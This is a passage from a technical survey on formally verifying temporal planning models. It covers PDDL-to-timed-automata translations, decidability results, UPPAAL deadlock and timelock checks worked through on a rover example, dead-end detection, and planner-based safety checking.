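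A condition that must hold throughout an action needs extra protection, because another automaton could make it false partway through. Heinz and colleagues use counters as locks. A repair adds 1 to the lock on "the match is lit" when it starts and subtracts 1 when it ends, and no action may put the match out until the lock is back to zero. The lock has to be a counter because several running actions may depend on the same fact, and the first to finish must not remove the protection from the others.

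This encoding requires the starts and ends of actions to be at least a small time ε apart. Clock constants have to be whole numbers, so the translator makes ε the unit of time. If ε is 0.001 seconds, a duration of 5 seconds becomes 5,000. The separation rules out the only plan for the 5-second fuse, because a repair that starts 0.001 seconds after the match is lit will still be going when the match burns out. A checker would report that no plan exists, which is correct under this rule but wrong for a modeller who allows simultaneous starts.

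Planning problems can have thousands of actions, and a checker slows down as the number of clocks grows. Heinz and colleagues therefore begin with a cruder translation in which all actions share one clock and only one can run at a time. If the search finds no plan, they divide the actions into more groups, each with its own clock, and search again. Any plan found is valid, but a failed search shows that no plan exists only in the last round, when the grouping no longer excludes any plan. In the cellar example, the first round always fails because the fuse must be mended while the match is burning, and the two actions cannot overlap when they share a clock.

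*Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time* (Gigante, Micheli and colleagues, 2020) encodes the whole planning problem in a single automaton. Giving each combination of facts its own location would make the automaton exponentially large, so the encoding stores facts in clocks. Each fact has its own clock, and the fact is true if that clock is 1 ahead of a shared reference clock and false if the two are equal. All clocks rise at the same rate, so the difference stays the same as time passes. Time passes in only one location. When the automaton leaves that location, it reads the facts, chooses which actions to start or end, applies their effects and returns.

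This construction keeps the automaton small enough for a proof about complexity. It is less suited to a practical checker because it uses one clock for each fact and five for each action. It also needs guards that compare the difference between two clocks with a constant, and ordinary extrapolation can produce false alarms with such guards. However, Gigante and colleagues allow actions to start together if they do not interfere, and they handle durations that vary within a range, whereas Heinz and colleagues assume fixed durations.

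Wang and Abdulaziz combine the two approaches. They keep the separate four-location automata, integer variables and lock counters, and add two clocks for each action, one showing the time since it last started and the other the time since it last ended. The starting and ending locations are urgent, so no time can pass in them. An action goes through four steps:

| Step | Conditions | Changes |
|---|---|---|
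| inactive → starting | start conditions hold; no lock on any fact to be made false; no interfering event at this instant | apply start effects; reset start clock |
| starting → running | lasting conditions hold | add 1 to their locks |
| running → ending | duration within its limits; no interfering event at this instant | subtract 1 from the locks; reset end clock |
| ending → inactive | end conditions hold; no lock on any fact to be made false | apply end effects |

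Two events interfere if one changes a fact that the other requires, or if one makes a fact true and the other makes it false. Before an event occurs, the automata test that the clock for each interfering event is greater than 0, because a clock at 0 means that event has just happened. In the cellar with three fuses, every repair needs the free hand when it starts and releases it when it ends. Each of the three starts is tested against all three starts and all three ends, and each end against all three starts, which gives 3 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 27 clock conditions. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least ε" in these conditions requires interfering events to be at least ε apart.

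A main automaton sets the initial facts and moves to its goal location when the goal holds and no action is running. A plan for the 5-second fuse corresponds to a run that begins with a short wait. All clocks start at zero, so without the wait every event would appear to have just happened.

1. The match goes from inactive to starting and is now lit.
2. The repair goes from inactive to starting and occupies the hand.
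3. The match goes from starting to running.
4. The repair goes from starting to running. The match is lit, so the repair can lock that fact.
5. Five seconds pass. The repair goes from running to ending and releases its lock.
6. The match goes from running to ending.
7. The match goes from ending to inactive. Nothing locks the light any more, so it goes out.
8. The repair goes from ending to inactive. The fuse works and the hand is free.

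The main automaton can then move to its goal location. The order matters even among steps that take no time. For example, the lock prevents the match from going out before step 5.

If three fuses each take 2 seconds to repair, at most two repairs are complete when the match has burned for 5 seconds. A third repair in progress keeps its lock on the light. The match's automaton can move to ending, where it is stuck and no time can pass, or stay in running beyond 5 seconds, which puts its duration permanently outside the limits. Either way, an action is still running and the main automaton cannot reach its goal.

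### May an action overlap itself?

Each of these encodings gives an action only one automaton or one set of clocks, so the action cannot start again while it is already running. Two repairs of different fuses count as different actions, but two simultaneous repairs of the same fuse with the same match would be one action overlapping itself. Gigante and colleagues show that this detail can determine whether planning is decidable at all:

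| | Interfering events at least ε apart | Interfering events merely not simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| **No self-overlap** | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| **Self-overlap allowed** | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Without self-overlap, planning with durations is no harder in the worst case than classical planning, which is also PSPACE-complete. If self-overlap is allowed but interfering events must be ε apart, the number of copies of an action that can run at once is limited to the longest duration divided by ε, because the start of an action always counts as interfering with itself. A translator can create that many separate copies and forbid each from overlapping itself. A 2-second repair with an ε of 0.001 seconds needs 2,000 copies. The number can be exponential in the length of the problem description, because a very small ε takes only a few digits to write. This raises the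 problem to EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with input size.

Without a minimum separation, any number of copies of an action can start within one second. Gigante and colleagues use this to encode an undecidable puzzle, which asks whether square tiles can cover a rectangle of any size. Rules specify which tiles may be next to or above each other, and the first and last tiles are given. Each tile becomes an action that lasts one time unit. The first row consists of the actions that start before any action ends, so it can be any length. After that, ends and starts must alternate, so each action that ends is followed by one that places a tile directly below it. The start conditions check the new tile against its neighbours to the left and above. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether a plan exists is also undecidable.

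PDDL2.1's formal definition requires only that interfering events not be simultaneous, and mentions ε later as a help in validating plans. Under that definition, planning in PDDL2.1 is undecidable if an action can overlap with itself. Recent work tends to forbid self-overlap for this reason. Wang and Abdulaziz forbid it, and *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) does too. The restriction seems mild in practice. To allow three overlapping transmissions, a modeller can give the action a channel number from 1 to 3 as an extra parameter, which makes them three different actions.

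### What translation leaves out

Some planning models have no equivalent in timed automata. Dierks, Behrmann and Larsen, in *Proceedings of the AIPS-02 Workshop on Planning via Model-Checking* (edited by Kabanza and Thiébaux, 2002), translate PDDL into UPPAAL's automata up to the level that has durative actions. Their translation can handle one of their examples, filling a jug, which takes longer the emptier the jug is, because the duration is known when the action starts. They stop before the next level, where an action's effect may depend on how long the action took. Such effects would let a model add up durations, which requires stopwatches and makes reachability undecidable.

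The translations also restrict numbers. Heinz and colleagues leave them out and translate only facts that are true or false. Wang and Abdulaziz allow integers, and their translator tries to work out a finite range for each one from the model. It starts with the initial value and repeatedly applies every action to the range found so far, widening the range until it stops changing. If there are two spare fuses, and each repair requires at least one and uses one up, the range starts as just 2, widens to 1–2, then to 0–2, and stops there.

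To make sure this process ends, the translator widens a growing range to the next number in a fixed list taken from the model, or to infinity if there is none. A counter of how many matches have been lit therefore appears unbounded, even though the cellar contains only one match, which can't be lit twice. Wang and Abdulaziz can decide only problems for which they find finite ranges. They also reject division, because the automata would round the result.

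The translation does not fully enforce numerical conditions that must hold throughout an action. Locks protect only true-or-false facts, so the translation checks a numerical condition at the start and end of the action but not in between. Suppose a robot needs a battery level of at least 3 throughout a lift. If another action drains the battery to 1 halfway through and a third recharges it before the lift ends, the automata accept the run although the plan is invalid. The translation is therefore an over-approximation, and a run that reaches the goal may not correspond to a valid plan.

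The Mars Express translation leaves out constraints for a different reason. Maintenance sessions must be two to five orbits apart, but Cesta and colleagues explain that this rule is built into the planner's solver rather than the model. A faithful translation of the model therefore allows sessions at any spacing, so it over-approximates the plans the solver is supposed to produce.

False alarms waste time, but engineers can detect them by replaying the run on the original model. A translation that loses runs is more dangerous, because the checker produces no run to replay. If a typing error changed the rover's guard on leaving gotoRock from c1 ≥ 5 to c1 ≥ 25, the invariant c1 ≤ 20 would prevent the rover from ever reaching the rock. The checker would then report that every safety property about carrying the rock holds. The query `E<> Rock.withRover` would expose this mistake, which is a good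 reason to check that the automata can perform ordinary actions before checking safety properties.

A translation can also lose runs through a much subtler error. Suppose that two planks can stand only by leaning on each other. Raising plank A has the immediate effect that A is up and the lasting condition that B is up. Raising plank B has the immediate effect that B is up and the lasting condition that A is up. The only plan is to raise both at the same instant. If an encoding applies an action's start effects and checks its lasting conditions in a single step, neither plank can be raised first, and the checker wrongly reports that no plan exists. In Wang and Abdulaziz's encoding, both actions apply their effects before either checks its lasting condition, so both planks can be raised.

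Cesta and colleagues point out that translation by hand can take weeks or months and is prone to error. Their program takes seconds. Automation removes copying mistakes, but a fault in the program can affect every model it translates. A model checker checks only the automata it receives, so even a flawless search establishes nothing about the planning model if the translation has lost a relevant run. Wang and Abdulaziz consider encodings like theirs too complex to trust by inspection, and use a proof assistant to prove that every valid plan has a corresponding run of the automata.

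## How are deadlocks found, and which of them are real faults?

Once a planning model is expressed as a network of automata, `A[] not deadlock` is a natural first query because the engineer can run it without knowing anything about the mission. But the query reports harmless states, such as a finished mission, and misses states in which the mission has already failed.

### What the deadlock query tests

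UPPAAL's `deadlock` condition describes a single state, so the ordinary forward search can check it. The condition covers the whole network, so a state does not count as a deadlock if even one automaton has an action available.

The check for deadlock freedom fails for the truck and the car, but the counterexample may be the run in which both vehicles reach their destinations. The query `A[] deadlock imply goal`, with `goal` replaced by the actual goal condition, allows a deadlock only in states where that condition holds. The checker then returns the run that leaves the truck in Berlin and the car in Rome, both with empty tanks.

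The truck is also stranded in two other reachable states, in which the car is still in Paris or Berlin. Neither is a deadlock, because the car can drive. In this small model the search finds the stranded truck anyway, because the car eventually runs out of fuel too. But if the car had a radio that could send its position at any time, some action would be possible in every state. `A[] not deadlock` would then hold even though the truck could still get stuck in Berlin.

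Endless useless activity of this kind also occurs in robot software. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) automatically generate supervisors from logical specifications. A supervisor is a program that decides which of a robot's abilities to use next. Some specifications allow an ability to fail again and again. A supervisor can meet such a specification and still enter a cycle in which the robot always has another action to take but can no longer reach the goal, and some supervisors generated in the experiments did. Conner and colleagues therefore check each supervisor separately for deadlocks and for such traps, and their software does not build a controller if it confirms either defect.

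### Can the goal still be reached?

A model has no dead ends if, from every reachable state, some run leads to the goal. In computation tree logic (CTL), a language for properties of branching futures, this property is written `AG EF goal`. AG means "in every state of every run", and EF means "some run from here reaches". The property fails for the truck and the car because the goal is unreachable from exactly three states, those where the truck is in Berlin.

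Linear temporal logic (LTL), the other common language for such properties, cannot express this one, because an LTL formula describes single runs and holds for a model if it holds on all of them. Gordon, in lecture slides from Cambridge, proves this with two small models. The first has a state s₀, where the system may stay or move on, and a state s₁, where the goal holds and the system remains, so the goal always remains possible. The second has only s₀, where the system stays forever, so the goal is never possible. Every run of the second model is also a run of the first, so any LTL formula that holds for the first must also hold for the second, and none can express a property that only the first has.

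UPPAAL's queries resemble CTL, but they cannot nest one "some run" or "all runs" quantifier inside another, except through the built-in `-->` operator. The model checker NuSMV accepts nested CTL formulas for finite models without clocks. PRISM, a checker designed mainly for probabilistic models, also accepts CTL (PRISM manual, *Non-probabilistic Properties*). For timed automata, Bowman and Gomez point to Kronos, which has a richer query language than UPPAAL but generally a slower algorithm. For those who prefer to write proofs, *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 2016) gives a method for establishing "always possibly" properties in a formalism based on single runs.

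Removing the clocks from a timed model so that NuSMV can read it is risky because this adds runs that the timed model doesn't allow. These runs can hide a real dead end or produce a false one. An UPPAAL user can instead test one suspected state at a time by making it the initial state and checking `E<> goal`. If the property fails and the original model can reach the state, the state is a dead end.

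### The rover's second visit to the rock

Khatib and colleagues report no deadlock query for the rover, so its result has to be worked out by hand from their automata. `A[] not deadlock` fails because of the second trip to the rock, and this is the shortest counterexample:

| Rover | Rock | Time on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| atS | atL | 0 |
| gotoRock | atL | 0 to 10 |
| getRock | atL | 5 to 30 |
| gotoRock | withRover | 8 to 39 |
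| getRock | withRover | 13 to 59 |

The rover cannot leave getRock without the signal `ch1`, which the rock's automaton can send only from atL. When the rover arrives at getRock for the second time, the rock is already on board, so the signal can't be sent. Waiting doesn't change this, so the rover is in a deadlock as soon as it arrives. The state is also a timelock because getRock has the invariant c1 ≤ 9, and time stops 9 units later.

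Driving home first only postpones the problem, because the rock stays on board and the rover may spend at most 10 units at the spacecraft before it has to set out again. The rover can avoid the problem only by staying in gotoS forever, which the model permits because the drive home has no time limit.

An obvious repair is to unload the rock on arrival, by replacing the rover's edge from gotoS to atS and giving the rock's automaton an edge back:

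```
edge gotoS -> atS         ch2!   reset c1
edge withRover -> atL     ch2?   reset c2
```

The value atL now has to mean "a rock is waiting at the site", since nobody carries the old one back there. Unloading fixes the route through the spacecraft, but the run in the table never goes to the spacecraft. The rover can still go straight from getRock back to gotoRock with the rock on board. So the engineer must also delete that edge, or guard it so the rover can take it only if another rock is waiting and there is room to carry it. With a single rock, that guard is never true, so it has the same effect as deleting the edge.

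After both changes, only four combinations of locations are reachable, and the rover can move on from each of them, so `A[] not deadlock` holds. The rover is still not guaranteed to return, so `Rock.withRover --> Rover.atS` fails because of the run that stays in `gotoS` forever. `AG EF Rover.atS` holds because the rover can always still reach `atS`.

### A fault in the model, or a fact about the task?

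The rover's deadlock can reasonably be called an artefact, because the direct return is meant for fetching another rock and the example contains only one. A larger model would have a timeline for each rock.

But more rocks would only delay the deadlock. With two rocks and no unloading, the rover gets stuck on its third visit instead of its second. The model has no rule for what the rover should do when no rocks are left, and the 10-unit limit at the spacecraft forces it to go looking for one anyway. That looks like a real omission, though a forgivable one in an illustration.

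Whether the omission matters depends on how the planner uses the model. Shrinah and Eder argue that many counterexamples are runs no sound planner would produce, because they never reach the goal or go wrong only after reaching it. To exclude runs that go wrong afterwards, they block every transition once the goal holds. This makes every goal state a deadlock, so a deadlock query needs the form `A[] deadlock imply goal`. When the goal is to have the rock on board, this query holds in the unrepaired rover model, because the rover always collects the rock before it gets stuck.

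But a mission usually involves more than one planning problem. If the next problem requires a second sample and starts with the first rock still on board, no plan exists. A deadlock that is harmless for one goal can therefore be a fault for a series of goals, which limits any check tied to a single goal.

Shrinah and Eder also warn that engineers who chase invalid counterexamples may restrict a model unnecessarily. For example, deleting the rover's direct return is correct for one rock, but in a model with several rocks it would prevent a rover with room for two from collecting two rocks in one trip.

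Some dead ends in standard planning benchmarks appear to be encoding mistakes, while others belong to the task. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) attributes those in the Dining-Philosophers and Optical-Telegraph benchmarks to apparent bugs in the encoding, such as actions that don't always update a queue's contents correctly. In the Airport benchmark, two planes can meet head-on along a line of segments where neither can change direction, and in Mystery, a vehicle can waste scarce fuel. These last two dead ends are part of the task, so removing them would make the models worse. A reported state should be judged by whether the real system could reach it, and real systems do deadlock, as the Remote Agent did in flight.

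### When time stops before the danger

It is tempting to dismiss a timelock as a harmless oddity of the model, but it can make a dangerous model pass a safety check. Suppose that the rover's drive home takes between 5 and 20 units, like the drive out, and that its battery lasts 60 units away from the spacecraft. A new clock b, which the rover resets on leaving atS, measures the time away. The safety property is:

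`A[] (not Rover.atS) imply b <= 60`

The unrepaired model has this property. At worst, the rover spends 20 units driving to the rock, 9 picking it up, 20 on the direct return and 9 waiting for a second pick-up that cannot happen. Time then stops in the model after 58 units, so b never reaches 60. A real rover would stay where it was, and its battery would be flat 2 units later.

Limiting the drive home also removes the only way out of the deadlock. Every run now ends in the timelock within 98 time units of the start, so any claim that something bad never happens after time 98 is true.

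The verdict on the battery depends heavily on how the engineer repairs the model:

| Model | Longest time away | Battery property |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 58, when time stops | holds |
| One rock, unloading, no direct return | 49 | holds |
| Two rocks, unloading, direct return if a rock is left | 78 | fails |
| The same, but direct return only if b ≤ 11 | 60 | holds |

A rover that collects two rocks in one trip may need 20 + 9 + 20 + 9 + 20 = 78 units, which is more than the battery allows. The timelock hid this danger because time stopped before the rover could start the last drive home. The limit of 11 in the last row is 60 minus the worst-case 49 units for the second drive out, the second pick-up and the drive home. The rover can leave the first rock after as little as 8 units, so the guard still allows some double trips.

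Gómez and Bowman describe how a timelock may stop time in a model before an unwanted state becomes reachable, even though the implemented system can still reach that state. A pass on a safety property is therefore weak evidence until the engineer has ruled out timelocks. The deadlock query detects the timelock in the rover model, but it would not if the rover had a radio that could send a message at any time. At 58 units the radio could keep sending messages without time passing, so `A[] not deadlock` and the battery property would both hold.

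Bowman and Gomez found such a case in a model of the Ethernet protocol for handling collisions between transmissions. A signal takes up to 26 microseconds to cross the network. A second station may start sending just before the first station's signal reaches it, and the collision signal may take another 26 microseconds to travel back. The first station may therefore detect a collision up to 52 microseconds after it starts sending, but the model let it accept the collision signal only during the first 26. After that, the network still had to deliver the signal by a deadline, but the station could not accept it, so time in the model stopped.

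The query `A[] not deadlock` passed nonetheless, because a station could notify the software layer above it that it was transmitting infinitely many times without any time passing. When Bowman and Gomez removed the notification, UPPAAL found the deadlock. Changing 26 to 52 in the guards corrected the error.

An engineer can look for such timelocks in UPPAAL by adding an automaton that resets a clock `t` each time it reaches 1, then checking `t == 0 --> t == 1`. If this property holds, the model has no timelocks. If it fails, the model may still have none, because the property requires time to pass on every run, while freedom from timelocks requires only that time can pass from every state. This weaker condition is another "always possible" property, which Kronos can check and UPPAAL can't.

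Timelocks can often be ruled out with less computation. If every loop in the automata resets some clock and has a guard that requires the same clock to reach at least 1, each pass through a loop takes time, and infinitely many actions cannot fit into a finite period. A model with no deadlocks then has no timelocks either. In the repaired one-rock model, every round trip takes at least 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 units, so the deadlock query is sufficient.

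Bowman and Gomez also discuss a variant of timed automata in which a deadline can force an action only if the action is possible. Under that rule, the stuck rover would wait at the rock while the clocks kept running, b would pass 60, and the check would correctly fail. UPPAAL doesn't work this way, but a modeller can get much the same effect by adding a location with no time limit, which the rover enters when a pick-up fails.

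### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A safety property can also be vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because the situation it covers never occurs. *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) gives the example of a rule that whenever a rover is moving, all its instruments are stored. If a mistake in the model prevents the rover from ever moving, a model checker still reports the rule as true.

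The simplest precaution in UPPAAL is to accompany every "if p then q" rule with `E<> p`. Raimondi and colleagues go further and test whether each condition in a rule makes a difference. A run adequately tests a condition if the rule holds on that run but would fail if only that condition's truth values were different. Their tool expresses this requirement as a "trap formula" and passes it to the planner as an extra constraint. For the condition "stored", the plan must obey the rule throughout and include a moment when the rover moves with its instruments stored.

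One test of this method used a rover model from a planning competition. One rule required that if the rover has analysed the soil at a waypoint, it must eventually communicate the data. The planner found no plan that tested the communication condition, because the model contained no soil analysis for that waypoint. Failing to find a plan can help an engineer decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that no plan exists, since some planners miss valid plans.

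Lamport defends checks of this kind in *Proving Possibility Properties*. Everyone knows that the user of a cash machine can press a button, but the proof checks that the mathematical model allows it, and a model that doesn't is wrong. These checks would not have exposed the battery problem, because the rover does drive and collect a rock before time stops.

### Searching for dead ends

A model with dead ends can still be good if whatever chooses the actions avoids them. A rule for choosing actions in each state is called a policy, and *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) calls a policy safe if it never reaches a dead end.

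If the state graph is small enough to store, a program can easily find every dead end. It starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set, until nothing changes. The reachable states left over are the dead ends. In the truck and car example, the program collects six states, and the remaining three are dead ends. The difficulty is the size of the graph. *The FF Planning System* shows that deciding whether a planning problem has any dead ends is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method can be expected to work in general.

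Planners therefore often use a quick test that recognises only some dead ends. In this test, actions never make a fact false. If the goal cannot be reached even then, the state is certainly a dead end. The test correctly recognises the dead end when the truck is in Berlin with an empty tank. But it misses the dead end when the road from Rome to Paris is missing and the truck is still in Rome with half a tank. After the truck drives to Berlin, the test counts the tank as both half full and empty, so the truck can drive on to Paris. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* reports the same weakness for the fuel in Mystery and for the planes in Airport, which can pass through each other because the space between them always counts as free.

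When a planner does recognise a dead end, it can use it to identify other states to avoid. The planner in *PRP Rebooted* (2023) drops facts from the state's description as long as the test still shows a dead end. The truck is stranded in Berlin with an empty tank wherever the car is, so one short description covers all three dead ends. The planner then works backwards to find and rule out the actions that lead to such states, here the drive from Rome to Berlin on the last unit of fuel.

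Actions with uncertain outcomes require a stricter notion, because a path to the goal may depend on luck. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) gives an algorithm that alternates two steps until nothing changes:

1. Remove every action that might lead to a known dead end.
2. Mark every state that no longer has a path to the goal as a dead end.

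Suppose a rover can take a sandy shortcut, where it may get stuck for good, or a longer road on rock. The stuck state has no path to the goal, so the algorithm marks it as a dead end and removes the shortcut. The starting state still has a path along the road. Without the road, the algorithm would mark the starting state as a dead end too, even though the shortcut might have worked.

An engineer who wants to correct a mistake also needs to know where it happened, which may be well before the end of the counterexample. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, study this problem for learned policies. They call a state "safe" if some policy is certain to avoid all failure states from there. A fault is an action chosen in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one. If deadlocks count as failures and the rover model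 has unloading but still allows the direct return, the fault is the decision to turn back from getRock. The later step into getRock is not a fault, because the rover had no alternative by then.

Locating faults requires many such safety decisions, so speed matters. Working backwards from the failures takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states to work through. TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm that searches forward from the state in question, is fast on the existing benchmarks, but it can follow the same states along every possible path. Schmalz and Jain construct a problem with 2d + 2 states on which it follows all 2ᵈ paths. Their algorithm starts from a given policy and changes only the choices that turn out to be unsafe. Its worst case is polynomial in the size of the graph. It performs about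 as well as TarjanSafe on the benchmarks and scales exponentially better on a problem based on the game Flappy Bird.

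## How is it proved that no plan passes through an unsafe state?

Every plan for the rover corresponds to a run of its automata, so if no run reaches an unsafe state, no plan passes through one. The most direct way to prove safety is therefore with an `A[]` query, which checks every reachable state, including any that no plan would visit.

### The battery query

An engineer first writes a condition that picks out the unsafe states. Sometimes a combination of values is enough. If the rover must never drive home without a rock, the query is `A[] not (Rover.gotoS and Rock.atL)`. The battery limit also needs the clock b, which measures the time since the rover left the spacecraft:

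`A[] (not Rover.atS) imply b <= 60`

In the repaired model with one rock, the rover unloads on arrival, cannot turn straight back to the site, and takes 5 to 20 units for each drive. The forward search stores five zones:

| Rover | Rock | Clock values after waiting | Longest time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| atS | atL | b = c1, c1 ≤ 10 | – |
| gotoRock | atL | b = c1, c1 ≤ 20 | 20 |
| getRock | atL | 5 ≤ b − c1 ≤ 20, c1 ≤ 9 | 29 |
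| gotoS | withRover | 8 ≤ b − c1 ≤ 29, c1 ≤ 20 | 49 |
| atS | atL | 13 ≤ b − c1 ≤ 49, c1 ≤ 10 | – |

The longest trip takes 20 + 9 + 20 = 49 units. On the drive home, the fourth zone's bounds, b − c1 ≤ 29 and c1 ≤ 20, give b ≤ 49, which contradicts b > 60. When the rover sets out again, b resets to zero and the state is back in the second zone, so the search stops with five zones that cover any number of trips.

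The query still holds when 60 is replaced with 49 but fails with 48, so the battery has 11 units to spare. That margin depends on the 20-unit limit on the drive home, which the repair added. Khatib and colleagues set no such limit in their model, and without one the query fails because the rover can stay on the road forever.

### Giving the planner the unsafe state as its goal

Planners and model checkers search the same graph, so an engineer can also give a planner the unsafe condition as its goal. Any plan it finds is a counterexample. If no plan exists, the unsafe condition is unreachable. In the truck and car example, a one-step plan reaches the goal "truck in Berlin with an empty tank", but no plan reaches "car in Madrid" because the car runs out of fuel in Rome.

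Albarghouthi, Baier and McIlraith proposed this approach for systems in general in *On the Use of Planning Technology for Verification* (2009). According to Shrinah and Eder, the method translates the model of a system into a planning model and uses the negation of the safety property as the goal. Liveness takes more work because the plan has to reach a state, record it and return to it without the required event happening in between, which shows that the system could repeat that loop forever.

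Planners use heuristics that steer the search towards the goal by estimating how far away each state is. A planner may therefore find a fault in a model that is too large to search completely. Raimondi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer planners to model checkers, and add that durations and costs in PDDL are hard to translate into a model checker's language. Edelkamp, Kellershoff and Sulewski (2010) translate concurrent C and C++ programs into PDDL so that planners can find the bugs in them. Heuristics help much less when the unsafe state is unreachable, because the planner must then rule out every route to it.

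*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reversal and then repairs the model automatically. In its example, an office has received an application with all its documents but has concerns about the client. No application should be both escalated and approved. A planner reaches that state in three steps, by submitting the application, escalating it and then approving it directly.

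A repair can add a precondition to an action, remove a fact from those the action makes true, or add a fact to those it makes false. Each change can remove plans but cannot create new ones, so a repair never creates another way to reach the flawed state. The fastest method succeeded on all 90 test problems. It finds the part of the flawed state that the fewest actions can bring about, and deletes that effect from those actions. On the synthetic problems, it made 47.8% more changes on average than necessary. Another method lists every plan and computes the smallest set of changes that blocks them all, but it ran out of memory on 43 of the 90 problems.

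The definition of a repair has a serious gap, because it doesn't require the system's legitimate goals to remain reachable. Deleting "approved" from the effects of direct approval would count as a repair, even though direct approval could then no longer approve anyone. Some of the computed repairs were just as crude. In a model of stacking blocks, one option gave an action the impossible precondition that block d sits on top of itself, which permanently disables the action.

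### What a planner's failure means

Raimondi and colleagues saw engineers at NASA Ames checking planning models against flight rules by hand, relying on their knowledge of the mission. The researchers' tool, PDVer, derives its trap formulas from the rules automatically. The formulas adapt a test standard for the most critical avionics software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "a or b", three tests are enough: only a true, only b true, and neither true.

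PDVer extends this idea to rules about whole runs. In LTL, the rule about storing instruments while moving is G(¬moving ∨ stored), where G means "always". Two of the tool's derivation rules are needed here. To test a condition inside an "or", the other side must be false. To test a condition inside "always", the rule must hold throughout and the condition must make the difference at some moment, which LTL writes with F, "eventually". The trap formula for "stored" is therefore:

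G(¬moving ∨ stored) ∧ F(moving ∧ stored)

For "moving", the second part becomes F(¬moving ∧ ¬stored). The plan must include a moment when the rover stands still with an instrument out, since the rule would have failed there if the rover had been moving. PDVer writes these formulas as constraints in PDDL 3, a version of the language that can restrict the whole course of a plan:

```
(:constraints (and
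  (always   (or (not (moving)) (stored)))
  (sometime (and (moving) (stored)))))
```

This is a positive test, meaning that the planner ought to find a plan. A negative test asks for something that the model should not allow, such as `(sometime (and (moving) (not (stored))))`. Raimondi and colleagues distinguish six outcomes:

| Case | Test | Does the model allow such a plan? | Does the planner find one? | Interpretation |
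|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | positive | no | no | nothing in the model can exercise the condition |
| b | positive | yes | no | the planner missed a valid plan |
| c | positive | yes | yes | the test succeeds |
| d | negative | no | no | the model rules out the violation |
| e | negative | yes | no | the planner missed a violation |
| f | negative | yes | yes | the model has a fault |

An engineer sees only the planner's answer, so they can't tell case a from case b, or case d from case e. Confusing d with e is the dangerous mistake, because when the planner finishes normally without a plan, a missed violation looks the same as a proof of safety. If the planner runs out of time or memory, the engineer at least knows that the check was inconclusive.

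Many planners discard options that look unpromising, so they can finish without searching every possibility. Suppose a planner considers only actions that bring the goal closer by its own estimate, and the only route to the unsafe state starts with a detour. The planner rejects the detour, runs out of options and reports that it found no plan. This is acceptable in ordinary use because the search is faster and any plan it finds is still valid. In verification, however, failing to find a plan this way does not prove that the unsafe state is unreachable.

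The way a tool writes a test can also cause a failure. One of PDVer's tests was for the rule that if a rover is at a place x, it must eventually have a rock analysis for x. PDVer treated x as "every waypoint", and the planner found no plan. When Raimondi and colleagues replaced x with a waypoint that the rover visits, the planner found one.

A planner's failure to find a plan counts as proof only if the planner is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, and has finished its search. Breadth-first search of a finite model is complete as long as it discards only states it has already seen. Pozanco and colleagues, for example, confirm each repair by running a planner again and verifying that no plans remain. Wang and Abdulaziz go further and produce a certificate that a separate program can check.

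### Turning the planning problem into a formula

*Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning* (Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, 2017) translates the whole planning problem into an LTL formula with added variables for rational numbers, without using automata or a planner. The problem is written in ANML, a planning language that can express PDDL's durative actions. A sequence of states that satisfies the formula describes a plan, with a state for each moment at which something changes.

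The variable t is the current time and ω is the time at which the plan ends. Each action has a variable that is true while the action runs, and two more for its start time s and duration δ. The formula requires that:

- t starts at 0 and increases until ω, after which nothing changes;
- an action that starts at s ends exactly when t = s + δ;
- every condition holds, and every effect occurs, at the time the model specifies;
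- a fact changes only when exactly one effect accounts for the change.

The paper's example is the dark cellar, with one match that burns for 5 time units and two fuses that each take 2 units to repair. One valid plan lights the match at time 2 and starts the repairs at 2.25 and 4.75. In the corresponding sequence of states, events occur at times 2, 2.25, 4.25, 4.75, 6.75 and 7, so the second repair ends 0.25 units before the match goes out.

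Let D be the part of the formula that describes the model's actions, and P the part that describes the initial state and the goal. Cimatti and colleagues prove that D ∧ P is satisfiable exactly when the problem has a plan. They use this formula to test, for instance, whether every plan must achieve a particular fact along the way. Similarly, if u describes an unsafe state and D ∧ P ∧ F u is unsatisfiable, no plan passes through that state.

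Leaving out P makes the query much broader, because D alone describes what the actions can do from any initial state and for any goal. Cimatti and colleagues use this broader query to check whether an action can ever be executed, or whether two actions can ever run at the same time. If it finds no violation, the result holds for every problem built on the model. But any violation it does find may start from a state that could never occur.

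In tests of the encoder, the model checker nuXmv quickly answered the queries on all the small handwritten ANML models. It also proved that every action is executable in all the models from the temporal track of the 2014 International Planning Competition. It could not handle the competition's realistically sized planning problems, because replacing each action template with one action for every combination of objects makes the formula huge, and the checker has no heuristics to guide it.

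Satisfiability in this logic is undecidable in general, so nuXmv may never finish, but it can prove that no plan exists in some cases where most planners would search forever. Like the translations into timed automata, the encoding forbids an action from overlapping with itself, so an "unsatisfiable" result doesn't rule out plans with such overlaps.

### Counterexamples that no planner would return

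Checking D ∧ P restricts the search to plans, while `A[]` covers every reachable state. Shrinah and Eder argue that checks of planning models should always be limited to plans, because the wider check can return counterexamples that no sound planner would produce.

Shrinah and Eder take an example from earlier work by Smith and colleagues, who used the model checker Spin to check whether a planner's model allowed plans that wasted resources. The goal was to schedule five activities that each produce a block of data. The buffer holds four blocks, and two other activities can empty it. Spin returned a run that scheduled both emptying activities first, when the buffer was still empty. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, which left no room for the fifth. Shrinah and Eder object that this run doesn't achieve the goal.

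Here, a valid planning counterexample is a plan that achieves the goal, violates the safety property, and contains no shorter subsequence of actions that would also achieve the goal. The last condition excludes plans that violate the property only because they include actions the goal doesn't require.

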